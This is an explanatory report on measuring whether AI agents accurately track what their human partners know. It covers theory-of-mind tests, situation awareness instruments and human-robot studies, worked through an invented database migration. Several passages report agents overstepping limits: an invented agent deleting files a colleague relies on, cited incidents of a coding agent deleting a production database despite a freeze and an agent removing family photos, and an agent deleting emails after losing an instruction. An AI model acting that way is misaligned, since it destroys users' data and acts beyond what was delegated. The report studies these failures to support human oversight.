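# Measuring whether AI agents keep accurate models of what their human partners know

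## What does it mean for an agent to know what its partner knows?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and changes things along the way by editing files, running commands or sending messages. Most agents work for a person who sets the goal, answers questions and reviews the results. The agent and the person rarely have the same information. For example, the agent may have read log files that the person will never open, and the person may have been in meetings that the agent has no record of. To decide what to report, what to ask and what to leave unsaid, the agent needs a partner model, which is an estimate of what the person knows and believes about the task.

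Researchers can test a partner model as they would test any other prediction, by comparing it with the thing it predicts. The comparison only works if they keep four things apart:

- the true state of the task (which files exist, which settings apply, when the deadline is)
- the agent's belief about that state
- the person's belief about that state
- the agent's estimate of the person's belief, which is the partner model

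An agent's "belief" here means only what the agent would answer if asked, or what its actions presuppose. This definition doesn't depend on whether machines have minds.

A partner model is accurate when it matches what the person believes, even if that belief is false. If a user thinks a job finished an hour ago but it is still running, an accurate partner model records that the user thinks it finished. An agent can therefore be right about every detail of the task and still have a poor partner model. A belief divergence is a difference between what the person believes and either what is true or what the agent believes is true. The definition covers both because the agent may be the one who is mistaken.

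*Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) uses the same four quantities and shows how an error in one can cause an error in another. In its cooking game, a person and a simulated robot make soup together, and either may see only part of the kitchen. The program updates the robot's belief from what the robot can see, then updates the partner model from the part of that belief that falls within the person's field of view. At one point the person sets a plate down on a counter that the robot cannot see. The robot's belief still has the person holding the plate, and so does the partner model, although the person almost certainly knows where the plate is. Any partner model that starts from the agent's own beliefs and removes what the person could not see will have this fault, because it cannot include anything the person knows and the agent doesn't.

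### False belief and ignorance

A partner model depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others, including beliefs one knows to be false. False beliefs matter most for testing because an observer who shares another person's belief can report it correctly by stating their own, without thinking about the other person.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test around this in 1983. Children watched a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moved the object, and the experimenter asked where the character would look for it on returning. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they saw, but 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of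 six- to nine-year-olds did.

The best-known version is the Sally-Anne task of Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to her own box. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble and then, as controls, where it really is and where it was at the beginning. Every child answered both control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing preschool children and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed, all by pointing to where the marble really was.

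Both the controls and the pattern of errors carry over to agents. A probe is a question that tests what a person or model knows. A wrong answer to a probe about a user's belief has at least two possible causes: the agent may have misjudged the user, or it may have lost track of the facts. Only a control question can distinguish between them. The typical mistake is to report one's own knowledge as the other person's belief, and adults can make it too. *Principles of belief acquisition. How we read other minds* (Pascarelli, Quarona and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that adults are prone to overlook another person's lack of visual access, which is what makes Sally's belief false.

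Ignorance differs from false belief. Sally would be ignorant if she had never known where the marble was, but she has a definite, wrong belief about its location. According to the theory of mind entry in OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, children in North America and Europe understand that a person can lack knowledge before they understand that a person can hold a false belief. Apes and monkeys seem to understand that others can lack knowledge, but it is doubtful whether they understand false belief.

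A user who knows that they don't know a setting will look it up or ask, but a user who is wrong about it will go ahead without checking. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its formal description of a user, who chooses whatever actions would be best if their belief were true. Those actions make sense to the user, which is part of why the mistake is hard for others to spot.

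An agent that keeps a list of what the user has and has not seen therefore has only part of a partner model. Baron-Cohen and colleagues similarly distinguished their task from "line of sight" tasks, in which a child works out what is visible from another position. A child can solve those with spatial skill alone, without attributing beliefs to anyone.

### An invented example: one day's database migration

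In an invented example, Maya runs a small company's order system. At 9:00 she asks an agent to move the system's database to a new server by the end of the day, adjusting the new server's settings as needed for the copying. Before her first meeting, she looks at the settings page, which shows a 30-second limit for a single query, and notices a folder of old export files on the disk.

At 11:20 the agent raises the time limit to 300 seconds, because large tables take more than 30 seconds to copy, and posts a notice in the project channel. Maya never opens the notice. At 13:00, in a meeting, she agrees with the finance team to put off the switch to the new server until Friday, but she forgets to tell the agent. At 14:00 the agent runs a clean-up script to free disk space. The script deletes the export files, which her colleague Tom's sales dashboard reads every night. At 15:30, between meetings,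 Maya writes to the agent that she is glad the copying is over, though it isn't finished.

| Fact | True state | Agent's belief | Maya's belief | Agent's estimate of Maya's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a query | 300 seconds | 300 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Progress of the copying | 40 of 52 tables | 40 of 52 tables | Complete | Complete |
| Old export files | Gone | Gone | Still on the disk | Still on the disk |
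| What uses the export files | Tom's dashboard | Nothing | No belief | Nothing |
| Switch to the new server | Friday | Tonight | Friday | Tonight |

The partner model correctly represents Maya's beliefs about the copying and about whether the export files exist, although both beliefs are false. It is wrong about her beliefs on the other facts, and each time the agent has attributed its own belief to her. The child who points at the box where the marble really is makes the same mistake. The agent does worse on the date of the switch, because the belief it attributes to Maya is out of date and she knows the correct date.

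The unopened notice is a missed update, meaning an event or message that changed the task but did not reach the person. Here it produced a stale belief, one that was true when the person formed it and has since become false. Maya saw "30 seconds" on the settings page at 9:00, so she may now tell a developer that any runaway query will stop by itself after half a minute. A missed update does not always produce a stale belief. If Maya had never looked at the settings page, she would not have known the time limit and would probably have checked before giving advice. A false belief that was never true, such as her belief that the copying is complete, is not stale.

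The agent's mistake about the time limit was treating a posted message as a received one. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, makes the same distinction in its simulated environment. The user and the agent each have their own view of the state, so an order's status can be in the system without the user having seen it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) also distinguishes what an assistant has proposed from what it has established with the user. A proposal may authorize action if the user accepted it, but not if the user never acknowledged it. By that standard, the agent has announced the new time limit but has not established it with Maya.

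Written records can be as out of date as memories. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes a team whose repositories contained outdated material, and suggests that systems help people ask what has changed since someone recorded a decision. If Maya had pasted the morning's settings into a planning document, anyone who consulted it would have made the same mistake she did.

How did the agent get the copying right? Maya's message gave her away. Ruan and colleagues describe this kind of inference with Bayes' rule:

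P(b | o, g, τ) ∝ P(τ | o, g, b) × P(b | o, g)

Here b is a belief the user might hold, o is what the user can observe, g is the user's stated goal, and τ is the record of what the user has done so far. The first factor on the right measures how well the belief would explain those actions. The second is how common the belief is among people who see the same things and want the same result. If a user keeps rechecking a configuration that is correct, they most likely suspect that it is wrong. Behaviour can reveal beliefs whose origin the agent never observed, so it fills some of the gaps in evidence about access. But the agent gets very little of this evidence when the user does few things it can observe, such as on a day spent in meetings.

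The deletion of the export files is an unnoticed side effect, meaning a change caused by the agent that the person neither asked for nor knows about. The agent knows that the files are gone and that Maya thinks they are still there, so it has the information it needs to tell her. Whether it does so is a question of functional theory of mind, which is action that takes account of another's belief, as opposed to literal theory of mind, which is answering questions about that belief correctly. The agent does not know about the damage to Tom's dashboard, and no partner model, however good, could prompt it to report something it does not itself represent. At most, it could mention the deletion and hope that Maya asks around.

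Side effects of this kind also happen in practice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. They coded 38 as "limited visibility", where users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do, and 261 as "boundary violation", where the agent reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated. In one case, a user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. In another, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database despite an explicit freeze on changes, and the founder learned of it afterwards.

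Wang and colleagues warn that their counts describe reported incidents and do not estimate how often such failures happen. For side effects, the record is also biased because an incident can enter a public repository only after someone has noticed it.

### Why long tasks make the problem harder

In a short exchange, the person reads each reply as it comes, so the agent can fairly assume the person saw everything it wrote. Most use is still like this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code, was about 45 seconds. But the longest stretches were growing, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users let the agent run without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users.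 Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still watching its work.

Later figures from the heaviest users are much higher. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on June 11, 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which requires several agents at once. OpenAI's staff use Codex far more intensively than its customers do, so these numbers are a poor guide to ordinary practice, but nobody working at that scale could follow each agent's work as it happens. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) observe in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* that even during short waits, people tend to turn to other activities, which can fragment their attention.

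In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents on several projects. Eleven rarely read their instruction files in full once the files had grown, and could not confirm which rules the agent followed. Ten seldom read the agent's code line by line and inspected it only when results were wrong. One opened his agent's stored memories and found more than a thousand lines. When users read this selectively, the fact that an agent delivered a report is weak evidence that its partner read it, and a longer report may well convey less.

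People also forget what they have read. The developers forgot specific agreements after days away from a project, and *Project Progress Desk* (2026), which presents a tool for following many agent projects at once, describes a similar difficulty in recalling, after a few days, how far a project has come, which approaches someone has tried and which agents are waiting for an answer. A partner model for a long task therefore has to allow for forgetting. If Maya had read the notice about the time limit and come back to the project two weeks later, she might have remembered "30 seconds", and an agent relying on a log that showed she opened the message would have wrongly concluded that she knew the limit.

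A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. When a long task fills the window, the software around the model replaces the history with a summary, which is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that this history includes the user's messages and the model's own replies, and that whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model in later steps.

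*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured what compaction drops. In one programming benchmark, the task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of them, and by the tenth about two were gone. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as specifications of what to build. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for suggestions of emails to delete and tells the agent not to act until told to. The summary omits that condition, and when the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

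Salle and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the information is stored. An agent can recover its progress on the task by rereading its files, but a remark made only in the conversation is stored nowhere else. The researchers counted lost instructions, not lost knowledge about the user, but much of the evidence for a partner model is also stored only in the conversation: which notices the agent posted, which of them got a reply, and what the user's messages revealed. After a compaction at 17:00, Maya's agent could still read the time limit off the server and count the tables it had copied. Its only evidence that she thought the copying was over was her remark at 15:30, which it would lose unless the summary happened to include it.

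## What do measures of team situation awareness capture?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were testing what people know in the middle of a task long before AI agents existed. Pilots and air traffic controllers depend on information that changes by the minute, and someone who falls behind may not realize it. The field calls a person's grasp of what is going on their situation awareness. Mica Endsley's definition, the most widely used, divides it into three levels. In the example of the database migration, Maya would have all three if she did the following:

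- Perception (Level 1): she notices that the agent has copied 40 of the 52 tables.
- Comprehension (Level 2): she understands that the new server cannot take orders yet, because some of the data is still on the old one.
- Projection (Level 3): she expects the copying to finish well before Friday's switch.

An error at one level tends to cause errors at the levels above it. Maya wrongly believes the copying is complete, so she will also misjudge whether the new server is ready and whether it is safe to turn off the old one.

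*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) examines 14 earlier reviews, all of which refer to Endsley's three levels. But Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected that situation awareness is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Their objection matters less for testing a partner model, which only has to match what the person believes about particular facts.

### Asking people about the situation

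The best-supported test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. It works as follows:

1. Researchers break the job down into goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision needs. They write questions about that information.
2. Participants practise the task, including the pauses, in three to five trial runs.
3. During the real run, the researcher stops the simulation at a random moment and blanks the displays, so that nobody can prepare for the pause or look up an answer.
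4. Each participant answers questions at all three levels from memory. An air traffic controller might have to give an aircraft's altitude, say whether two aircraft are too close together and predict which one will need new instructions next.
5. The simulation resumes. The researcher scores each answer against the true state at the moment of the pause.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends at least two or three pauses per run, three to six minutes apart and no longer than two minutes each, with 10 to 15 questions per pause. It also advises against adding up scores across levels of awareness. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) found differences between levels that a single total would have hidden. They had 30 people search a cluttered room alongside a four-legged robot, guided by either augmented-reality glasses or a phone. The glasses improved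 perception of the robot, but not comprehension or projection, and they did not improve awareness of the surroundings at any level.

The main self-rating questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), is much cheaper to use. After the task, participants rate how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had available and how well they understood what was happening. The usual score is

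SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

where supply is the attention the person had available. The researcher never needs to know the true state, so nothing in the score depends on whether the participant was right. This is a serious fault in a test for missed updates, because people who missed one usually don't know that they did. At 15:30 Maya would probably give herself high marks for understanding.

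Most studies that compared SART scores with answers to factual questions found no significant correlation, though some found a moderate one. SART scores rise with people's confidence and workload, and people who have just done well may overrate their awareness. In one study that recorded both the accuracy of each answer and the person's confidence in it, SART scores correlated positively with confidence and negatively with accuracy.

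Confidence is still worth recording next to each factual answer, because it helps to tell ignorance from false belief.

### How far can SAGAT be trusted?

Endsley looked at 152 studies in which SAGAT should have shown a difference between two conditions, such as two display designs, and found that it did in 85.5% of them. In the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure, the figure was 94%. It was only 64% for the best-known alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which people answer questions while the task continues and the displays stay on.

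These percentages probably make SAGAT look better than it is. A study counts as a success if it shows the difference that researchers expected, so the percentages depend on how often those expectations were right and on whether journals published the failures. *Measuring Situation Awareness* also notes that all its evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from two reviews by Endsley, who invented the technique, although those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. There is little evidence on reliability. In one study of nursing students, a standard measure of how strongly answers to different questions correlate ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

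Measuring task performance is no substitute for asking people what they know. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. People can perform well through luck or good habits, and a well-informed person can still lack the skill to use that knowledge.

None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT's pauses harmed performance or increased workload, whereas 6 of 15 studies of SPAM found some harm. But these results don't answer Sarter and Woods's objection that the questions can change what people recall and what they consider relevant. A question about the copying might prompt Maya to check it. Her performance would not suffer, and might well improve, but the researcher would have removed the false belief they wanted to study. This may be tolerable in a 20-minute simulation,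 but on a task that runs for days, one question on the first morning could affect every later measurement.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, considered SAGAT so intrusive that they measured awareness and teamwork in separate experiments. In the awareness experiment, 48 people watched a person and an AI partner build a house in Minecraft, pausing every two minutes to answer questions. The questions covered what both partners were doing (Level 1), what the AI could do and which facts it took into account (Level 2), and what it would do next (Level 3). Showing people how the AI made its decisions improved awareness at Levels 2 and 3 but made no significant difference at Level 1. One weakness of the design is that people can anticipate pauses that come every two minutes, and another is that people who only watch have more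 attention to spare than those who play.

Hiding the displays also affects what SAGAT measures. In *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a computer simulation over several days and answered questions with the display either covered or visible. Scores improved with practice only when the display was covered. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly, also predicted scores only in that condition. Endsley's review, however, found no support for a link between SAGAT and working memory.

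To find stale beliefs, it works better to question people with the displays off, even though people who work with AI agents can usually look things up. If Maya is sure that the time limit for a query is 30 seconds, she won't look it up, so her answer from memory is the better guide to what she will do.

### From one person's awareness to the team's

The simplest team measure is the average of the members' SAGAT scores. It fits poorly with Endsley's own definition of team situation awareness, which requires every member to know what their job requires them to know. A crew whose members score 100%, 100% and 10% has the same average as a crew in which everyone scores 70%, but only the first crew has a member who knows almost nothing about the situation.

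Shared situation awareness is narrower, covering only the facts that two members both need. To measure it by team probe-recall, the researcher pauses the whole team at once, asks each member the same questions separately and compares the answers. *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) lists five possible outcomes for a pair, taken from earlier work by Debra Jones and Endsley: both are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, both are wrong in different ways, or both are wrong in the same way.

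Suppose that at 15:30 a researcher asks Maya and her colleague Tom four questions, each about a fact they both need. Tom has read the notice about the time limit, but Maya has told him that the copying is over, and nobody has told him about the new date for the switch.

| Question | True state | Maya's answer | Tom's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the time limit for a query? | 300 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |
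| How far has the copying got? | 40 of 52 tables | Complete | Complete |
| Where are the old export files? | Gone | Still on the disk | Still on the disk |
| When is the switch? | Friday | Friday | Tonight |

Each teammate answers one of the four questions correctly, so the team's average is 25%. They give the same answer to two of the questions, so their agreement is 50%. Both shared answers are wrong, which makes their accurate shared awareness 0%.

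Agreement can fall as people become better informed. If Maya learns that the copying is unfinished and doesn't tell Tom, the average rises to 37.5% while agreement drops to 25%. Jones and Endsley classed identical wrong answers as shared but inaccurate awareness. Saner and colleagues count awareness as shared only if it is also accurate, which is the safer rule for any team that has to act on that awareness.

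Their own study shows how hard this is to score outside a laboratory. Seventeen people, most of them serving in the armed forces, went through five simulated rescue operations over three days. The Army, the Navy and Special Operations each had a separate room, and a fourth, joint room was meant to coordinate them. Staff gave news of incidents to one room at a time, and the participants had to pass it on. At three random moments in each operation, everyone stopped and, without talking to each other, answered seven questions, such as how many incidents they knew of and who was coordinating each rescue. There were only seven questions because one busy staff member had to supply the correct answers.

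Ordinary scoring doesn't adequately penalize imaginary incidents. Saner and colleagues therefore multiplied each person's accuracy on the details by a correction for the number of incidents they reported. Someone who reports four incidents when there are three is off by a third, so their score shrinks to about two-thirds of what it was. For each pair of participants, they then compared scores on each question:

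similarity = 1 − |(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ + p₂)|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of correct answers that the two people gave, and the similarity is set to zero if neither got anything right. On the four questions in the table, where every answer is either right or wrong, the formula correctly gives Maya and Tom a similarity of zero. It works less well when one question covers several incidents, because it compares how much two people know and can miss differences in what they know. For example, if there are two incidents, and one person can name only the first coordinator and the other only the second, both score 0.5 and their similarity is 1, although they have no correct answer in common.

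Pairs with close links to the joint room shared less awareness than other pairs, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. They concluded that a person's role and position affect how much awareness they can share with others. The 136 pairs were formed from only 17 people, each of whom belongs to 16 pairs, so they are far from being 136 independent observations.

### Shared mental models

A shared mental model is team members' common understanding of the task and of each other. It changes more slowly than situation awareness. Maya's knowledge that an unfinished copy leaves orders behind on the old server is part of her mental model, while her belief about how many tables are left is part of her situation awareness. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed that teams turn shared mental models into situation awareness as a task unfolds. People who understand the work the same way tend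 to interpret new information the same way, and can better anticipate what their teammates need to hear.

To measure similarity, researchers usually choose a set of concepts from the task and ask each member to rate how closely every pair of concepts is related. Ten concepts give 45 pairs. The researchers can correlate two members' ratings, or convert each set of ratings into a network that links closely related concepts and calculate the proportion of links that appear in both networks. If Maya's network has six links, Tom's has five and four appear in both, there are seven different links and the similarity is 4/7, or 0.57. Comparing each network with an expert's gives a separate measure of accuracy, which is necessary because two people can share a misconception.

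These measures are poor at detecting missed updates. Maya and Tom could have identical ideas about how databases work and still disagree about what happened at 14:00. If they score high, they are more likely to draw the same conclusion from a message they have both received.

### Does awareness belong to people or to the team?

Team probe-recall doesn't let people ask each other for facts they lack, as teams normally do. In *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, Gorman, Cooke and Winner question what it means for a whole team to be aware of a critical change, and propose a measure called CAST (Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams). The researcher introduces an obstacle during the task, such as a broken communication link, and records who perceives it, who tells whom and how the team responds, without stopping anyone to ask questions.

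In the migration example, a researcher could stall the copying and track who learns of it. The agent might detect the stall and message Maya, who might or might not warn the finance team. CAST would show where communication failed. It would reveal much less about a false belief that had not yet affected anyone's actions, such as Tom's belief that his export files are safe. A team might also respond well because one member did everything while the others noticed nothing.

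These methods reflect a disagreement about what team awareness is. On the distributed account, developed by Neville Stanton and others, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and tools. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) summarize the argument in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*. Members have different jobs, so they need compatible information rather than identical information. Team awareness depends on whether the right piece reaches the right member at the right time. Much of the information is also stored in instruments and documents. For instance, the server holds the list of copied tables, so nobody has to memorize it.

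Defenders of measuring people individually can accept most of this. Endsley's definition already limits shared awareness to the facts that both members need, so it is compatible with a division of labour. Researchers can also check individual answers against the truth and see who lacks which fact. Endsley's review found that shared awareness calculated from SAGAT scores predicted team performance. The distributed account has produced few comparable instruments. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found that many papers stressed the importance of system-level awareness, but few described specific tools for measuring it, and those few mostly built models of how information flows. Salmon et al., in *Situation awareness measurement*, had earlier noted a lack of techniques designed for command and control, where distributed teams are the norm.

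The distributed account has a stronger case when the goal is to explain an error. Sidney Dekker has warned that investigators use "loss of situation awareness" to blame individuals after an accident, when the more useful question is why the information never reached them. Tracing the message would show why Maya is wrong about the time limit. But the agent also needs to know what she believes, and no description of the system as a whole will provide that, because the correct limit can be on the server and in the project channel while she is still certain of the old one.

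### When one member is an AI

Gao and colleagues criticize earlier models for treating machines only as things for people to be aware of. Their framework gives the person and the AI the same kind of cycle, in which a mental model guides what each does and where it looks, and what it finds changes the model. A third cycle represents the team, and the members pass information between their own cycles and the team's. The framework combines the individual and distributed accounts conceptually, but it doesn't include a way to score a team.

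Researchers can easily put SAGAT questions to a machine. Gonzalez and colleagues did so years ago with a simulated military commander built on ACT-R, a program that imitates human thinking. They could score its answers, but they lacked the human data to tell whether it was aware of the same things a person would be. For a present-day agent, the equivalent of hiding a person's displays would be cutting off its access to files and tools, so it had to answer from its context window alone.

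More recently, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) questioned whether human and AI awareness should be treated as equals. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, they accept the idea of AI as a teammate but insist that people keep the final say over important decisions. On that view, good average awareness is not enough if most of it belongs to the agent, because the person needs to know enough to overrule the agent.

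Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, question whether agreement between a person and an agent will last. Theories of team awareness assume that members who keep exchanging information will correct each other's mistakes. Lou and colleagues argue that this may fail with agents, because an agent can change its plan partway through, give fluent explanations with little evidence behind them, and behave differently after a software update or as it accumulates memories. A person who reads a confident but mistaken report will agree with the agent, and both will be wrong. They warn that people can lose oversight even while they and the agent share awareness. The article is a commentary and reports no experiment, but its concern about timing applies to every test that relies on pauses, since a score taken at 11:00 can't reflect a setting that the agent changed at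 11:20.

These instruments measure what team members know, how similar their knowledge is, or how they respond to an event. None by itself scores one member's estimate of what another knows. On the four questions above, Maya's agent would get three right and Maya one, and they would agree on none. Two of the agent's four estimates of Maya's answers are right, but the accuracy and agreement scores would be the same if all four were right or all four were wrong. Paleja and colleagues' questions come closer to measuring such estimates, but they test a person's understanding of the AI. CAST would show that the agent never told Maya about the deleted files, but not whether it had misjudged what she knew or had judged correctly and kept quiet. To score the partner model, a researcher has to ask the agent what Maya would answer, and can then check its predictions against her actual SAGAT answers.

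## Can an agent predict how a person will answer questions about the situation?

A researcher can turn SAGAT into a test of an agent's partner model by having the agent predict the person's answers at each pause. If Maya says the copying is complete, the agent scores a point for predicting "complete".

We still need the true answers to judge how good a score is. Maya's agent would correctly predict two of her answers to the four questions in the previous section. An agent that gave its own beliefs as hers would score zero, because it is wrong about the date of the switch, the one thing she knows. An agent that always predicted the true answer would score one. Two out of four is therefore some evidence that the agent knows something about Maya specifically. If she had been right about everything, an agent could have scored four out of four by predicting the truth, and the test could not have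 distinguished an agent with a good model of her from one with no model.

### Two human players

*MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021) used this design with pairs of people who had to make a particular material in Minecraft. Each player had part of the recipe and some of the tools. Every 75 seconds the game paused and both players answered three questions, about what a player had already made, knew how to make and was making at that moment. The questions came in matching pairs: while one player answered "Have you created Blue Wool?", the other had to say whether their partner had. Each player's guess about their partner could then be checked against the partner's own answer.

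This shows how well a human teammate does, which is a useful standard for an agent. Over 100 games, players agreed about 80% of the time on which tasks were complete. Agreement on what the partner was making began at around 12% and passed 60% by the end of the game. Some of that rise may come from the game itself, since there is less left to make near the end, and some from the pauses, from which players learn what they will have to know about each other.

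Bara and colleagues then replaced one player with a neural network and scored its answers against the other player's. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. The best networks scored 0.54 on questions about completed tasks and 0.49 on what the partner knew, but less than 0.09 on what the partner was making, a question with 21 possible answers. These small networks are long out of date, but the order of difficulty makes sense because both players can see completed work but often can't see each other's current plans.

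### The cooking game

Kolb and Feigh tested a robot's model of its partner against real people's answers. In their cooking game, a person and a simulated robot carry three ingredients to a pot, wait ten seconds for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. Each round lasts up to 90 seconds, and the two can't talk to each other. The person can always see the floor plan, the appliances and the robot's position, but sees the rest of the kitchen only within a half-circle in front of their own cook.

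Every 30 seconds, the game stopped for two multiple-choice questions. Some were about perception, such as where the closest tomato was, and others were about comprehension, such as how many more soups the team could make. For location questions, an answer close to the correct one earned half a point.

Kolb and Feigh generated the predictions after the games, using software that replayed a recording of each one. The software built the partner model with the two filters already described, one for the robot's view and one for the person's. Using recordings let them vary how much the robot could see, across 14 settings, without recruiting new participants.

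They compared two ways of predicting an answer from the partner model. One used hand-written rules. To predict the answer about soups, for example, a rule counted the ingredients and plates in the partner model and calculated the largest number of soups they would allow. The other used GPT-4, which received a description of the game and the contents of the partner model and chose the person's most likely answer. The filters had already worked out what the person had seen, so the comparison tests how well GPT-4 reads a partner model but not whether it could build one.

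Kolb and Feigh recruited 42 people online and kept 30, dropping anyone who answered no question correctly or failed to cook soup. This is a sensible way to remove people who ignored the game, but it may also have removed those whose beliefs were furthest from the truth, for whom a partner model would be most useful.

The predictions matched people's answers only about 50% to 75% of the time, according to Kolb and Feigh's slides for a talk about the study. The researchers had expected the rules to do much worse when the robot saw less of the kitchen, but they found no significant drop in accuracy.

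When the robot could see everything, GPT-4 predicted people's answers somewhat better than the rules did, and Kolb and Feigh describe it as outperforming them. But the difference had a p-value of 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 9% of the time. When the robot's view was limited, the two methods performed almost identically. It is safest to call the overall result a tie. GPT-4 is still useful because it can attempt any question, while the rules can answer only those someone anticipated.

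A bigger problem is that the partner model in the cooking game matched people's answers almost exactly as often as those answers were correct. An agent could do about as well by always predicting the truth. If someone gets 13 of 20 questions right, such an agent will match 13 of their answers, or 65%. An agent with a good partner model should do better by foreseeing some of the seven mistakes.

People made many mistakes, but few came from changes they had no chance to see. Kolb and Feigh concluded that people quickly saw the changes that mattered but did not always remember them. A filter that tracks only what was in view cannot predict forgetting. As a result, the game was a poor way to distinguish an agent that tracks its partner from one that assumes its partner knows the truth. Rounds also lasted only 90 seconds, so beliefs had little time to become outdated.

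### A house rearranged while its owner is out

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, created a situation with many more stale beliefs. In their "Parents are Out!" scenario, the owner leaves a tidy house, and most of the objects in it move before they return. The owner then walks through the rooms for about a minute and wants to start something, such as cooking or cleaning. A robot follows and estimates where the owner thinks everything is. It does so as follows:

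1. It starts with a map of the tidy house, which serves both as its own belief and as its estimate of the owner's.
2. As it moves, it identifies objects with its camera and updates its own belief. If it sees a mug in a new place, it works out which of the mugs it knows about has most likely moved there.
3. When it sees the owner, it estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, and plots the route they probably took since it last saw them.
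4. It updates its estimate of the owner's belief with every object that would have been in the owner's view along that route, unless a wall was in the way.

The result is a whole map of objects, so Kolb and colleagues needed a way to measure how far apart two maps are. They call theirs SMCC, for Summed Minimum Cost by Class:

SMCC(A, B) = Σ minCost(A_c, B_c), summed over every class of object c

Here A_c and B_c are the positions of the objects of class c (the mugs, say) on each map. The minimum cost is the shortest total distance the objects on one map would have to move to match the positions on the other. Objects of the same class are interchangeable, so if one particular mug matters, it needs its own class. The researchers divide the total by the number of objects to get an average error in metres.

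Take an invented house with two mugs and a book, all along one hallway:

| | Mugs | Book |
|---|---|---|
| True positions | 1 m and 5 m | 9 m |
| Robot's belief | 1 m and 5 m | 8 m |
| Owner's belief | 1 m and 2 m | 3 m |
| Robot's estimate of the owner's belief | 1 m and 5 m | 3 m |

To compare the last two rows, pair the mugs at 1 m with each other and the mug at 5 m with the one at 2 m, which costs 0 + 3 = 3. The other pairing would cost 5. The book costs nothing, so the SMCC is 3, or 1 m per object. The same calculation gives the study's three error figures:

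- The inference error compares the robot's estimate with the owner's belief. Here it is 1 m.
- The owner's error compares the owner's belief with the truth. Here it is (3 + 6) / 3 = 3 m.
- The robot's error compares the robot's own belief with the truth. Here it is 1/3, or about 0.33 m.

SMCC is the same in both directions, so the owner's error is also the score of an agent that assumes the owner knows the truth. A partner model is worth having only if its inference error is lower than this baseline.

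In the simulated house, the inference error averaged about 0.36 m per object, which Kolb and colleagues describe as "substantially lower" than the owner's error. More than a third of the inference error came from the simulator, which doesn't report exactly where its cameras are pointing. Even when nothing in the house had moved, errors of up to 0.25 m remained. The owner's error fell during the tour but stayed above the simulator's error, so the owner still had some false beliefs at the end.

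The researchers also replaced parts of the robot's vision with perfect information from the simulator, but the error stayed between 0.34 and 0.38 m in every combination they tried. Leaving out the estimate of the owner's route also made no difference, presumably because the robot was close behind and seldom lost sight of them. A robot that saw the owner only occasionally would depend on that estimate much more.

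An average distance doesn't show how the errors are spread across objects. An average error of 0.36 m could mean that the robot is slightly off about every object, or that it is exactly right about nine in ten and 3.6 m off about the tenth, which might be the one the owner is looking for.

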